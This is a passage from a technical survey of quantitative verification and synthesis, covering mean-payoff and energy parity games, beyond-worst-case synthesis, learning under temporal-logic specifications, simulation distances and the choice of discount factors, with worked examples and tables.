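If the inspections are meant to catch faults before they do damage, making them ever rarer satisfies "infinitely often" but defeats its purpose. The penalty of minus infinity deters the controller from stopping inspections altogether but not from delaying them, and the payoff rewards every delay. A requirement such as F G good does not have this problem. If the parity objective requires only that certain states stop recurring, an optimal memoryless strategy always exists.

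### Putting a limit on the wait

One possible remedy is to reward inspections. If each inspection earns r in total, inspecting after every n loops gives a mean payoff of (n + r)/(n + 2). This rises with n when r is below 2, falls when r is above 2, and stays constant when r is exactly 2, so no fixed reward makes a wait of 98 loops the unique best choice.

Another remedy is to require that the waits be bounded without specifying the bound, as Prompt-LTL does. *Parity Games with Weights* (2018) extends the idea from waiting time to accumulated cost and reduces a version of the problem to energy games with a parity objective. Such a requirement excludes the strategy with ever-growing waits but leaves the machine without an optimal strategy, because any strategy with bounded waits earns less than 1 and another with longer bounded waits earns more.

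The designer therefore has to choose how many loops may separate two inspections. With a limit of 98, the best mean payoff is 0.98, and the controller only has to count to 98. The table shows how much the limit lowers the payoff. Relaxing it to 998 loops would raise the payoff by only 0.018.

The designer could instead accept any finite-memory strategy with a payoff of at least 0.98. The waits between inspections would then be bounded, because a controller that completed a cycle without an inspection would repeat it forever and never inspect again. But the bound depends on the strategy, and inspecting after every 998 loops would also be acceptable.

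### Energy with a parity objective

*Energy Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2010) requires that the energy total never fall below zero and that the play satisfy a parity objective. If some starting credit is enough, then (n − 1)W is still enough, where n is the number of states and W is the largest absolute weight. However, the controller may now need a lot of memory, even without an opponent. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a depot. The only charger is four steps away and adds 1 unit per step, while each step of the trip uses 10. The robot has to charge for 80 steps on every round trip, so it must count to 80. A memoryless robot would either stay at the charger forever or leave without charging.

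In general, n·d·W memory states are enough, where d is the number of priorities. This is exponential in the number of digits of W. Even so, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, because a winning strategy can alternate between simple parts. If the requirement is to visit certain states infinitely often, two memoryless parts are enough:

1. Collect energy, using only cycles that gain energy or that break even and include a required visit.
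2. Once the level is high enough, go to a required state, then start collecting again.

If the energy level never gets high enough for the second part of the strategy, the controller eventually follows only break-even cycles, which already include the required visits. A short proof can therefore list the two parts instead of the whole strategy.

To find the collecting part, Chatterjee and Doyen change the weights slightly. They add 1/(n + 1) to the weight of each transition leaving a state of priority 0, subtract 1/(n + 1)² for priority 1, add 1/(n + 1)³ for priority 2, and so on. On a cycle that visits no state twice, these changes total less than 1 in absolute value, so they cannot make a negative cycle positive or a positive cycle negative. A cycle whose total weight was zero becomes positive if its lowest priority is even and negative if that priority is odd. An algorithm for ordinary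 energy games can then find the strategy.

*Energy mu-Calculus* (2020) proves that if a controller can win with unlimited battery capacity, it can also win with a finite capacity of d(n − 1)W. For the robot and its charger, this is 80 units, exactly what a round trip uses. *ω-Regular Energy Problems* (Dziadek, Fahrenberg and Schlehuber-Caissier, 2022) provides a tool for related problems without an opponent.

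### From averages to credits again

With a parity objective, an average of at least 0 no longer guarantees that some finite credit is enough. Subtracting 1 from every weight turns the question of whether the machine can average 1 into whether it can average 0. Loops then have weight 0, and each inspection lowers the energy by 2. The machine can average 0 by inspecting ever more rarely, but no step restores the lost energy, so the inspections eventually use up any finite credit.

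Chatterjee and Doyen restore the equivalence by adding 1/(n + 1) to every weight before checking whether a finite initial credit is enough. The machine has n = 2 states, so each weight rises by ⅓. A loop now adds ⅓ to the energy level and an inspection lowers it by 4/3, so four loops make up for one inspection. The controller can therefore win the energy game, which correctly indicates that a payoff of 1 is possible.

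The bonus never changes the answer for the average, because the best value is always a fraction with a denominator of at most n. The largest negative fraction of this kind is −1/n, so if a controller can guarantee at least −1/(n + 1), the best value cannot be negative. But the energy game determines only whether the payoff is possible, and a strategy that wins it may not achieve that payoff. For example, inspecting after every four loops wins the energy game but earns only ⅔ in the original game.

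The reduction places mean-payoff parity games in NP ∩ coNP too. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) shows that the environment never needs memory in these games, even when the controller needs infinite memory.

The running time of the original algorithm was exponential in the number of priorities. *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games* (2018) greatly reduced this dependence, though the running time still grows with the size of the weights. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) starts from the case of two priorities and handles more by recursion. According to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), deciding whether a controller can reach a given payoff with two priorities takes time proportional to nmW, where m is the number of edges. This matches the best bound for plain mean-payoff games and improves on an earlier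 bound of n³mW by a factor of n², which is a million for a graph with 1,000 states.

### Several averages in order of importance

A designer may care about more than one measure of quality. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, consider a server that must answer every request, preferably soon and without unnecessary responses. They rank controllers lexicographically by several mean payoffs. Synthesis then requires solving a game with this lexicographic payoff, plus a parity objective if the specification requires something to happen eventually.

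Suppose a request arrives every ten steps. The first weight is −1 for each step a request waits, and the second is −1 for each grant that answers no request.

| Server | First average | Second average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants once, as soon as a request arrives | 0 | 0 | first |
| Grants at every step | 0 | −0.9 | second |
| Grants once, two steps late | −0.2 | 0 | third |

The late server ranks last even though it never grants unnecessarily, because fewer unnecessary grants cannot compensate for waiting. But this priority applies only to the average wait. If slow answers become rare quickly enough, the first average stays at 0 even as those answers take longer and longer.

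### Learning in a single lifetime

The algorithms above require the graph as input. Kazemi and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities of its decision process and must learn in a single run without resets. They assume that every state is reachable from every other. They also restrict the specification to "absolute liveness", which means that a satisfying trace still satisfies the specification after any finite prefix is added. F goal, G F visit and F G good all qualify, but G good does not, so the method cannot enforce a requirement that the agent never make a mistake.

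The basic method rewards an agent for taking accepting transitions of a Büchi automaton. However, the automaton can get stuck. If the specification requires that the proposition *a* eventually hold forever or eventually fail forever, the automaton may follow one alternative and be unable to switch to the other. The agent can therefore reset the automaton to its initial state, at a penalty. A memoryless policy here chooses each action based only on the current states of the process and the automaton. If the penalty is large enough, every such policy with the highest average reward also satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability.

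Without the restriction to memoryless policies, an agent could violate F G a and still earn as much on average as one that stays at a forever. It could see a for one step and reset, then see it for two steps and reset, and so on, leaving a briefly each time. As the resets become rarer, their effect on the average shrinks to zero.

Kazemi and colleagues combine a specification with a separate mean payoff by adding one bit of memory to the reward machine. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the ordinary reward, and the bit changes to 1 with probability β at each step. Once the bit is 1, the agent receives a penalty at each step until it takes an accepting transition, which resets the bit to 0. For any ε > 0, a small enough β and large enough penalties guarantee that the best memoryless policies satisfy the specification with the highest possible probability and achieve a payoff within ε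 of the best. If β shrinks towards 0 over time, the agent reaches the optimum itself, and in the inspection example, inspections again become ever rarer.

These guarantees require suitable constants, and the size of the penalty needed depends on the unknown environment. Kazemi and colleagues therefore tested the basic method and two earlier methods based on discounting, running each with 200 random combinations of settings per environment, for 10 million steps without restarts. In many environments, the earlier methods failed with every combination, whereas the basic method always succeeded with some.

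The new method's advantage largely disappeared when Kazemi and colleagues allowed the earlier methods to restart and tuned every method by hand. Still without restarts, the new method was the fastest in three of ten environments and tied in a fourth. Its largest lead was in an environment where it took 1 second and the two earlier methods took 10 and 20. In another environment it took 16 seconds, while both earlier methods took about 3.

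The tests of the combined objective covered seven small environments with 2 to 28 states and included no competing method. The agent satisfied the specification with probability 1 in all of them. Its mean payoff was within 0.005 of the optimum in six and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

One environment was a two-state version of the inspection example, in which the agent earned 0.999. The listed default for β, 0.05, would require an inspection about every 22 steps and limit the payoff to about 0.91, so inspections were presumably much rarer in the reported result.

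The choice of β controls only the average wait. With β = 0.05, the agent runs about 20 loops between inspections, but roughly one wait in 170 lasts more than 100 loops. A designer who needs a firm limit can put it in the specification, for instance by requiring that from some point on, at most 98 loops separate two inspections. This is still an absolute liveness requirement, and a policy that counts to 98 achieves the best possible payoff under it.

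## A guaranteed floor with a good expected value

The games in the last section assume an environment that may do anything, whereas a decision process assumes one that acts at random with fixed probabilities. A strategy that is best under one assumption can do badly under the other. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a commuter with an important meeting in an hour. The car takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than 60 in heavy traffic, and the bicycle always takes 45. The car is the fastest choice on average, but the commuter may miss the meeting. The bicycle has the best worst case, but another safe plan is faster on average. The commuter can try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and take the bicycle. This plan takes about 37 minutes on average and never more than 58.

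Beyond worst-case synthesis looks for plans of this kind. Its inputs are a game graph, a probabilistic model of the environment and two thresholds. One strategy must keep every outcome above the lower threshold, the floor, whatever the environment does. The same strategy must also have an expected value above the higher threshold if the environment follows the model. (For costs such as travel time, both inequalities are reversed.)

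### A safe action and a risky one

In another example from Bruyère and colleagues, a controller repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which takes two steps. The safe action earns 1 at each step. The risky action earns 0 at the first step and then either 9 or −1, with equal probability. The long-run average must stay above 0.

Always playing safe earns an average of 1. Always playing risky has an expected average of 2, but an environment that chooses −1 every time reduces it to −½. Randomising does not help, because a controller that plays risky with a fixed positive probability in every round could still play risky and lose every time.

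The solution is to keep a running total:

1. Play risky for a fixed number of rounds and add up the earnings.
2. If the total is positive, reset it to 0 and start again.
3. Otherwise, play safe until the total is positive, then reset it and start again.

| Risky rounds per stretch | Chance that the total is not positive | Safe rounds then needed | Worst average | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
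| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3 | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 5 | 0.04 | 1.999 |

Each cycle has a limited length and ends with a positive total, so the average stays above 0 even if every gamble fails. As the stretches get longer, the chance of needing repairs falls exponentially while the length of the repairs grows only linearly, so the expected average can come as close to 2 as the designer likes. This requires keeping track of the total, because a fixed schedule with enough safe rounds to cover the worst luck has an expected average below 5/3, however long its stretches are.

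A higher floor need not lower the expected average by much. With a floor of 0.9, it takes 15 safe rounds to make up for one lost gamble, and a controller that checks its total after every risky round has an expected average of only 1.12. Longer stretches of risky rounds between checks again bring the expected average as close to 2 as desired.

In this example, the floor protects the designer against a wrong model, but not against bad luck. If the model is correct, always playing risky has an average of 2 with probability 1, because wins and losses even out. The outcomes that the floor rules out therefore already have total probability 0.

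### Choosing where to end up

In a larger game, the controller must also decide which part of the graph to settle in. The algorithm of Bruyère and colleagues first shifts the weights so that the floor is 0 and removes all states from which the controller cannot guarantee it. It then looks for end components. An end component is a set of states that the controller can stay in forever if the environment follows the model, and in which it can reach any state from any other with probability 1. The algorithm accepts only components where the controller can guarantee the floor without leaving, sets all weights outside them to 0, and computes the strategy with the highest expected average.

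The controller follows this strategy until it is almost certain to be in an acceptable component. If it is in one by then, it alternates between gambling and repair as above. If not, it plays safe permanently. It also switches permanently to safe play if the environment makes a move that has probability 0 in the model. This precaution does not lower the expected value, because such moves never occur in the model.

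Guaranteeing the floor barely lowers the expected value within an acceptable component. The main loss comes from the components that the controller has to avoid. Suppose the floor is −1.5, and each two-step round in one region earns 4 with probability 0.9 and loses 4 otherwise. The expected average there is 1.6 per step, but a hostile environment could force it down to −2. The controller can leave at any time for a region where it loses 1 per step forever.

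A finite-memory controller's counter has an upper limit, and a losing streak long enough to empty the counter from that limit is certain to come. The controller must therefore eventually leave with probability 1, which makes its expected average −1. A controller with an unlimited counter can stay as long as its total after each round is positive. It leaves with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays forever, so its expected average is 1.08 and its average is never less than −1.

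### Why deadlines are harder

Bruyère and colleagues also study the shortest-path version of the problem, in which every step has a positive weight and the controller must reach a target before the total reaches a limit. Later steps cannot reduce the total, so a commuter who has spent ten minutes waiting cannot recover them.

The algorithm therefore starts by copying each state for every possible cost so far, up to the limit, and removing the copies from which the controller cannot be sure of reaching the target within the limit. Every strategy in the remaining graph that keeps heading for the target meets the limit, so a standard method can find the one with the lowest expected cost. No such construction works for mean payoff, because a strategy may accumulate any finite loss and make up for it later.

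| | Worst case alone | Expectation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff | NP ∩ coNP | polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Shortest path | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard, pseudo-polynomial time |

"Pseudo-polynomial" means polynomial in the values of the numbers rather than in their number of digits. A limit of 60 minutes requires about 60 copies of each state, and the same limit expressed in seconds requires about 3,600.

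The proof of NP-hardness uses a game in which the environment picks a random subset of a list of numbers and adds its sum to a total that the controller must keep low. The controller can then take an exit that adds little more, but only if the sum is low enough for the exit to be safe. The expected total therefore depends on how many subsets have a low enough sum, which is hard to count.

Memoryless strategies are enough for either demand alone, but a controller that must meet both may need pseudo-polynomial memory in either version of the problem. For example, suppose the total cost must stay below 61, a sure exit costs 30, and an attempt at a shortcut costs 2 and succeeds half the time. The best strategy tries the shortcut up to 15 times before it takes the sure exit, so it has to count its attempts. Unlimited memory can improve the result further for mean payoff, but not for shortest paths.

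### Several measures at once

*Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives* (Clemente and Raskin, 2015) considers objectives that involve several averages. In its example, a system serves two kinds of task, which arrive with equal probability. Its slow mode takes up to 60 units of time per task and uses 3 units of energy on average. Its fast mode takes up to 8 units of time and uses 15 of energy. Switching modes takes extra time and energy. The designer wants to use little energy while still guaranteeing an average time of 24.

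Clemente and Raskin give a schedule that serves one task in slow mode and then three in fast mode, with a worst-case average time of exactly 24 and an expected energy use of 14. Their general results imply that the system can use less energy. Longer stretches in each mode make the overhead of switching negligible and reduce energy use to about 11.3. That schedule still assumes that every task takes its maximum time, although tasks in slow mode take only 45 time units on average. A controller that tracks the time actually spent can use slow mode more often and reduce energy use to about 9.3, with the same guarantee.

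With floors on several averages, the problem is coNP-complete. With a floor on only one, it is in NP ∩ coNP, even if the designer sets expected-value requirements for several, and even if the controller may use infinite memory. This result, by Clemente and Raskin, settled a question that Bruyère and colleagues had left open. If each floor must hold only with probability 1, the problem takes polynomial time. But this weaker requirement no longer protects against a wrong model, and in the first example it would allow the controller to play risky for ever.

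### Requirements that cannot be averaged

Alternating between two strategies works for averages because one strategy can recover what the other loses. Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this can fail for parity objectives, because nothing can make up for a forbidden event that recurs forever. They look for a strategy that satisfies one parity objective on every run and another with at least a given probability.

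In a version of their example, a controller sends messages over two channels. Each attempt on the cheap channel succeeds with probability ½, and the expensive channel always works. Infinitely many messages must get through on every run, and with probability 1 the controller must use the expensive channel only finitely often. No strategy can guarantee both on every run, because the cheap channel might always fail.

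The controller can meet both demands as stated by trying the cheap channel i times for the i-th message before falling back on the expensive one. The chance of needing the expensive channel is ½ for the first message, ¼ for the second, ⅛ for the third and so on, so the controller uses it once on average over the infinite run. This strategy needs infinite memory. If a finite-memory controller always falls back after enough failures, its chance of needing the expensive channel stays above some fixed positive number, so it uses that channel infinitely often. Deciding whether a suitable strategy exists is nevertheless in NP ∩ coNP, as it is for parity games.

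*Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Guha and Raskin, 2020) lets a designer combine four kinds of demand: that an objective hold on every run, with probability 1, with positive probability, or on at least one run. The controller may now also need to randomise. For example, if one action achieves the first objective and another achieves the second, only a random choice gives both a positive probability. Deciding whether a controller can meet all the demands is still in NP ∩ coNP if only one is an "every run" demand, and takes polynomial time if none is.

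### Keeping the guarantee while learning

The floor depends only on which moves are possible, while the expectation also depends on their probabilities. An agent can therefore guarantee a requirement while it is still learning the probabilities. In *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (2018), Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin assume that the agent knows the possible moves and a lower bound on their probabilities, but must learn the rest, including the rewards.

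If the requirement is to avoid unsafe states, the designer can remove all dangerous actions in advance and then use any learning algorithm. But an agent can violate a parity objective by putting something off for ever, even if no single action is dangerous, so it must learn and satisfy the objective at the same time. In one example, action a is certain to keep leading back to a required state, while action b may earn more. The agent tries both often enough to estimate their rewards. If b looks better, the agent plays b for a long stretch, then a once, and repeats this for ever.

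When the whole process is a single end component, a finite-memory agent of this kind can satisfy the objective with probability 1 and is very likely to earn close to the best possible average. If some strategy can satisfy the objective on every run, an agent with infinite memory can also satisfy it on every run and is just as likely to earn close to the best average.

The lower bound on the probabilities removes the obstacle to learning described in the section on discounting. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that an agent cannot certify from samples alone that a policy reaches its goal with probability 1, but can learn to do so if it also knows such a bound.

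### What the designer counts as possible

The commuter's guarantee holds only because the model contains no punctures. If the designer adds one that could make the bicycle late, no plan guarantees arrival within the hour, even if the chance of a puncture is one in a million. A floor has to hold even if an opponent chooses which modelled events happen, but it doesn't cover events outside the model. The designer has to decide which events to include, and the algorithm cannot check whether that choice is sensible.

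The best possible average also depends on the time limit. If the commuter has to arrive within 46 minutes, only the bicycle will do, and the average is 45 minutes. A limit of 60 minutes allows an average of about 37, and without a limit the car brings it down to 33.

A floor on a long-run average also permits long bad stretches, like those of the growing-outage trace. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) therefore grades a run by its averages over short windows. A run reaches a given grade if, from some point on, every step begins a window within a fixed maximum length whose average is at least that grade.

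With any fixed window length of at least two steps, always playing risky has a grade of −½ with probability 1, because losing streaks longer than the window keep recurring. Always playing safe has a grade of 1, so it is now better in expectation as well as in the worst case. Synthesis also becomes simpler, because the controller needs only finite memory and switches at most once, from the strategy with the best expectation to a safe one. For a fixed window length, an algorithm can find the strategy in polynomial time.

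Even with a floor, an expected value doesn't show the spread of outcomes. The controller with the unlimited counter has an expected average of 1.08, but its average is −1 in a fifth of cases and 1.6 in the rest. A designer who cares about this spread can replace the expectation with a second threshold that most outcomes must reach. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) studies this for window averages, with a floor for every outcome and a higher threshold that outcomes must reach with probability 1, or with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Getting as close to 1 as desired is sometimes possible when probability 1 is not, but the controller may then need memory that grows exponentially with the number of states.

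## Distances between a specification and an implementation

The languages described so far grade single traces, and they grade a system only by its worst, best or expected trace. Simulation distances compare a whole system with its specification, step by step.

The Boolean starting point is simulation, which Robin Milner defined in 1971. The implementation and the specification are finite graphs with labelled transitions. One player moves through the implementation, and after each move a second player must make a move with the same label in the specification. The specification simulates the implementation if the second player can always do so.

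Suppose a server's specification has two states. In the first, the server may wait, which changes nothing, or receive a request, which leads to the second state. There, the only move is a grant, which leads back to the first. Two faulty servers repeat fixed cycles:

- The forgetful server repeats "request, grant, request, wait".
- The silent server repeats "request, wait".

The Boolean check rejects both, because the second player gets stuck at the first wait that follows a request.

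### Cheating at a price

*Simulation Distances* (Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, 2010) lets the second player cheat by taking a transition of the specification as if it had a different label. Each cheat carries a penalty of 1, and honest moves carry none. The second player tries to keep the long-run average penalty low, while the first player tries to raise it. The correctness distance is the average that results when both play optimally.

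Against the forgetful server, the second player can answer the bad wait by taking the grant transition, which carries a penalty of 1 and leads back to the first state. No strategy achieves a lower average penalty, so the distance is ¼. The silent server forces the second player to cheat every other step, so its distance is ½. If an implementation can behave in several ways, the distance depends on the behaviour that forces the most cheating.

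The cost can also be a scaled discounted sum. A system whose only errors come at its first ten steps fails the Boolean check but has a distance of 0 under the mean and about 0.1 under the discounted sum with λ = 0.99.

A server that waits forever has a correctness distance of 0, because the specification never requires a request. The coverage distance detects such a server by swapping the players' roles. The first player now moves through the specification, and the second must match each move in the implementation, again with a penalty for cheating. The waiting server has a coverage distance of 1.

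The robustness distance measures how often an accidental error by the implementation, such as emitting the wrong label on a transition, would be dangerous. At each step, the player for the specification decides whether to allow an error and incurs a penalty of 1 for forbidding it. The distance is the share of steps that incur the penalty, so lower is better. An incorrect implementation has distance 1.

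The table gives all three distances, under the mean, for the specification "never more than two bad steps in a row".

| Implementation | Correctness | Coverage | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always good | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| At most one bad step in a row | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| At most two bad steps in a row | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three bad steps, then a good one, repeated | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Four bad steps, then a good one, repeated | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
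| Always bad | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

In the first three rows, better coverage comes with worse robustness. An implementation that uses all the freedom the specification allows cannot tolerate any errors, so the specification has a robustness distance of 1 from itself. For error-correcting codes, the robustness distance is 1 minus the share of flipped bits the code tolerates. Sending every bit three times gives 2/3, because the code tolerates one flip in three.

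As Černý and colleagues point out, four bad steps in a row score better than three in the correctness column, even though they break the rule by more. In both cases, changing one label per cycle would repair the behaviour, but the longer cycle spreads that change over more steps. The distance measures how often someone would have to correct the system, which may have little to do with how much harm the system does.

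### Adding up distances

All three distances satisfy the triangle inequality. If an implementation is at correctness distance 0.1 from a design, and the design is at distance 0.05 from the specification, the implementation is at most 0.15 from the specification. This holds because the second player can match each move in the design and then match the design's move in the specification, cheating overall only when at least one of the two matches is a cheat. Engineers can therefore refine a system in stages and add up the errors.

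The distances of individual components also limit the distance of the system they form. If two components move in step, their joint distance is at most the sum of their distances, so components with distances of 0.25 and 0.1 have a joint distance of at most 0.35. If they take turns, their joint distance is at most the average of their distances, weighted by each component's share of the turns. For the same two components, that limit is 0.22 if the first takes 80% of the turns. Adding the same component to both the implementation and the specification cannot increase the correctness distance.

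Computing a distance means solving a game with mean payoffs or discounted sums. Because every cheat carries the same penalty, this takes polynomial time, but the time bound grows quickly with the size of the systems. For two systems with 100 states and 300 transitions each, the bound for mean payoffs is on the order of 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. For larger systems, one can merge states and compute upper and lower bounds on the distance instead. For an upper bound, each merged state of the implementation gets every move that any of its original states had, while each merged state of the specification gets only the moves that all of its original states had.

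### Simulation as a substitute for inclusion

The same kind of game can compare two weighted automata A and B. No algorithm can solve this task in general for nondeterministic mean-payoff automata. In the version by Chatterjee and colleagues, a challenger picks a label and a move in A at each step, and a simulator answers with a move in B on the same label. The simulator wins if the value of B's run is at least as high as that of A's run.

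If the challenger cannot see the simulator's moves, the game is equivalent to inclusion, because the challenger might as well choose the whole trace in advance. In quantitative simulation, the challenger sees every move, which can only help it, so if B simulates A, A's value is never above B's. The game is also much easier to solve when both players see every move. Deciding whether B simulates A is in NP ∩ coNP for both mean payoffs and discounted sums.

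Simulation can fail even when inclusion holds. Suppose every step has the label "yes" or "no", and A has weight 1 at every step. B starts with weight 1 and predicts each later label one step ahead, with weight 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every trace has a run of B whose predictions are all right, so both automata give every trace a mean payoff of 1, and inclusion holds. In the simulation game, however, the challenger sees each prediction and picks the other label, so B's run has a mean payoff of 0 and the test fails.

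Simulation distances have the same weakness. If a specification allows every trace but must fix each label one step ahead, an implementation that chooses its labels freely has a correctness distance of 1, the worst possible. The silent server, which never grants anything, had only ½. A large distance may therefore reflect how the specification is written rather than what it allows.

This problem disappears if B is deterministic, because B's state then depends only on the labels so far, so the challenger learns nothing by watching it. For automata over semirings, *Quantitative Simulations by Matrices* (2018) gives transformations that can make simulation succeed in some cases it would otherwise miss.

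### When the labels are measurements

De Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga (2005), in *Linear and Branching System Metrics*, measure the distance between systems whose propositions have values such as temperatures. The distance between two traces is the largest difference between their values at any one step, with optional discounting. The linear distance from one system to another is the smallest bound within which the second can match every trace of the first. For the branching distance, the second system must match each step of the first before the first takes its next.

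Two systems both start at 0 degrees. The first goes to 5 degrees and then to either 0 or 10, where it stays. The second goes either to 4 and then 0, or to 6 and then 10. Each trace of the first system stays within 1 degree of some trace of the second, so the linear distance is 1. But when the first system reaches 5, the second must go to 4 or 6, and the first can then end 10 degrees away from it, so the branching distance is 10.

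Both systems are deterministic in the sense that no state has two successors with the same temperature. With Boolean propositions and exact matching, determinism would make the two comparisons agree, but it does not here because 4 and 6 are both acceptable matches for 5. Computing the linear distance is PSPACE-complete even for deterministic systems, while the branching distance takes polynomial time. However, *Distances for Weighted Transition Systems* (2011) finds that linear and branching distances essentially always measure very different things, so the branching distance is not a reliable substitute for the linear one.

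If two systems are within 0.1 of each other under these metrics, in both directions and without discounting, then the value of any formula in a quantitative version of LTL differs by at most 0.1 between them. A designer can therefore check a simplified model and know how far off the result might be for the real system. But these metrics use the largest difference, which, like a minimum, does not reflect how often an error occurs. *Generalized Quantitative Analysis of Metric Transition Systems* extends the approach to averages and discounted sums.

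### Who sets the prices

A third faulty server repeats "request, wait, grant", so it answers every request one step late. Under the original penalties its distance is ⅔, larger than the silent server's, because each late grant counts as two errors, a missing grant and then an unexpected one.

*Synthesis from Incompatible Specifications* (Černý, Gopi and colleagues, 2012) lets designers replace the uniform penalty with an error model, a small automaton that sets the penalty for each mismatch, possibly based on earlier ones. One of the paper's error models adds a penalty of 1 for every step at which a grant is overdue and none when it arrives. Using this model changes the ranking of the three servers.

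| Server | 1 per mismatch | 1 per overdue step |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Silent | 1/2 | 1 |
| Late | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The late server moves from last to first in the ranking. The forgetful server's score still has a familiar flaw, because a grant for the next request ends the penalty for the request the server ignored.

Some choices of penalties violate the triangle inequality. If replacing a by b and b by c each carries a penalty of 1, but replacing a by c carries a penalty of 5, two small steps can lead to a large error. A polynomial-time algorithm can detect such violations. *Interface Simulation Distances* (Černý, Chmelík and colleagues, 2012) also takes the penalties as an input. Its distance applies to components with inputs and outputs, so a designer can use it to find the off-the-shelf component that best fits the requirements.

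### Requirements that cannot all hold

Error models also make it possible to build a system from contradictory requirements. In the main example of *Synthesis from Incompatible Specifications*, two processes share a resource, and each has a specification requiring the system to grant its requests immediately. When both request the resource in the same step, the system must violate one specification. A Boolean approach needs an extra rule for such conflicts, and someone has to rewrite that rule whenever either requirement changes. The quantitative approach instead looks for a system that minimizes the largest distance to any of the specifications.

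The table shows the distances of three schedulers from the two specifications, for two choices of prices.

| Scheduler | Late grant 2, needless grant 1 | Late grant 1, needless grant 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers process 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Alternates at every step, whoever asks | 1 and 1 | 10 and 10 |
| Alternates only when both ask | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

With the first set of penalties, the last two schedulers tie for the best result, although the second-to-last one grants the resource when nobody wants it. They tie because each distance reflects only the worst input. For the last scheduler, the worst input is a constant conflict, and the penalty for the other scheduler's needless grants is no larger than the penalty for that conflict.

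Deciding whether some system stays within given distances of a fixed number of specifications is coNP-complete, by a reduction to games with several mean payoffs. For two incompatible specifications, when all mismatches have equal weight, there is always a compromise system that is closer to both than they are to each other. The proof constructs a system that alternates between following each specification for long stretches. This roughly halves the average error, but a user might not accept a compromise that ignores their requirement for a thousand steps at a time.

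If the outputs are numbers, the system can choose the midpoint between the two demands. That is sensible for a heater with two users, but not for a door that one user wants open and the other closed. In *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020), Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah do not assign penalties to violations. They consider inputs that end in a repeating loop of bounded size, and construct systems that fully satisfy the specification on a guaranteed share of them.

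In a case study by Černý, Gopi and colleagues, the penalties determine the whole design of a code that must send blocks of three bits over a channel that may flip one bit. Each extra bit sent adds a penalty of e, and a wrong first, second or third bit adds 4d, 2d or d.

| e | d | Resulting code | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | sends six bits | none |
| 100 | 1 | sends only the three bits | first bit wrong |
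| 10 | 10 | sends the first bit three times and the others once | second bit wrong |

The paper's other case study schedules three tasks on an overloaded processor. One has a soft deadline, with a small penalty for every step of delay. The other two have hard deadlines. The paper describes any delay past a hard deadline as catastrophic, but its error model gives a missed hard deadline a single penalty of 10. When the penalty for each step of delay is 1, the scheduler interrupts the soft task to finish the hard ones. When it is 5, the scheduler favours the soft task over both hard ones. A designer who wants to treat a missed hard deadline as catastrophic has to make its penalty infinite, as the case study does for running more tasks at once than there are processors.

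## Choosing discount factors, quality functions and thresholds

Most graded specifications contain numbers, like the penalties in the processor example, that requirement documents rarely supply. "The server should answer promptly" does not imply a discount factor, nor does "an immediate answer is better than a late one" imply that a late answer is worth ½.

### Three discount factors, three winners

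The table gives the discounted sums of the three original traces, scaled as before so that a trace without faults has value 1.

| λ | Late collapse | Rare faults | Bad start | Best trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99996 | 0.9942 | 0.9044 | late collapse |
| 0.999 | 0.6323 | 0.9905 | 0.9900 | rare faults |
| 0.9999 | 0.0952 | 0.9900 | 0.9990 | bad start |

The late collapse is best for λ below about 0.9952, the rare faults are best from there to about 0.99904, and the bad start is best above that.

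All three factors in the table are defensible. Suppose the owner scraps the device with probability 1 − λ after each step. The discounted sum is then the expected number of good steps divided by the expected number of steps, and the three factors correspond to average lifetimes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. A designer who knows the average lifetime can therefore calculate λ, but only if the risk of scrapping is the same at every step. For example, if every device lasts exactly 1,000 steps, the late-collapse trace has no faults in that time and is the best of the traces, although it is the worst under λ = 0.999, which gives the same average lifetime.

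The right λ also depends on the length of a step. If a controller acts once per second with λ = 0.99 and an engineer speeds it up to ten actions per second, λ should rise to about 0.999. Leaving it at 0.99 makes the controller discount the future ten times as fast.

In some applications, the discount factor λ serves only to make a learning algorithm converge or to reduce the variance of its estimates, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. Its value then has nothing to do with the task, but it still determines which behaviour counts as best.

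### Same order of traces, different order of policies

The request formula G (req → (X grant ∨ ◇½ F grant)) gives prompt service the value 1, late service ½ and a missing grant 0. Replacing ½ with ¾ leaves the order of these three outcomes unchanged, but it can reverse the order of two policies, such as a server that always answers late and one that answers promptly with probability 0.6 and otherwise never answers.

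| Constant in the formula | Expected grade, always late | Expected grade, prompt or never |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ¾ | 0.75 | 0.6 |

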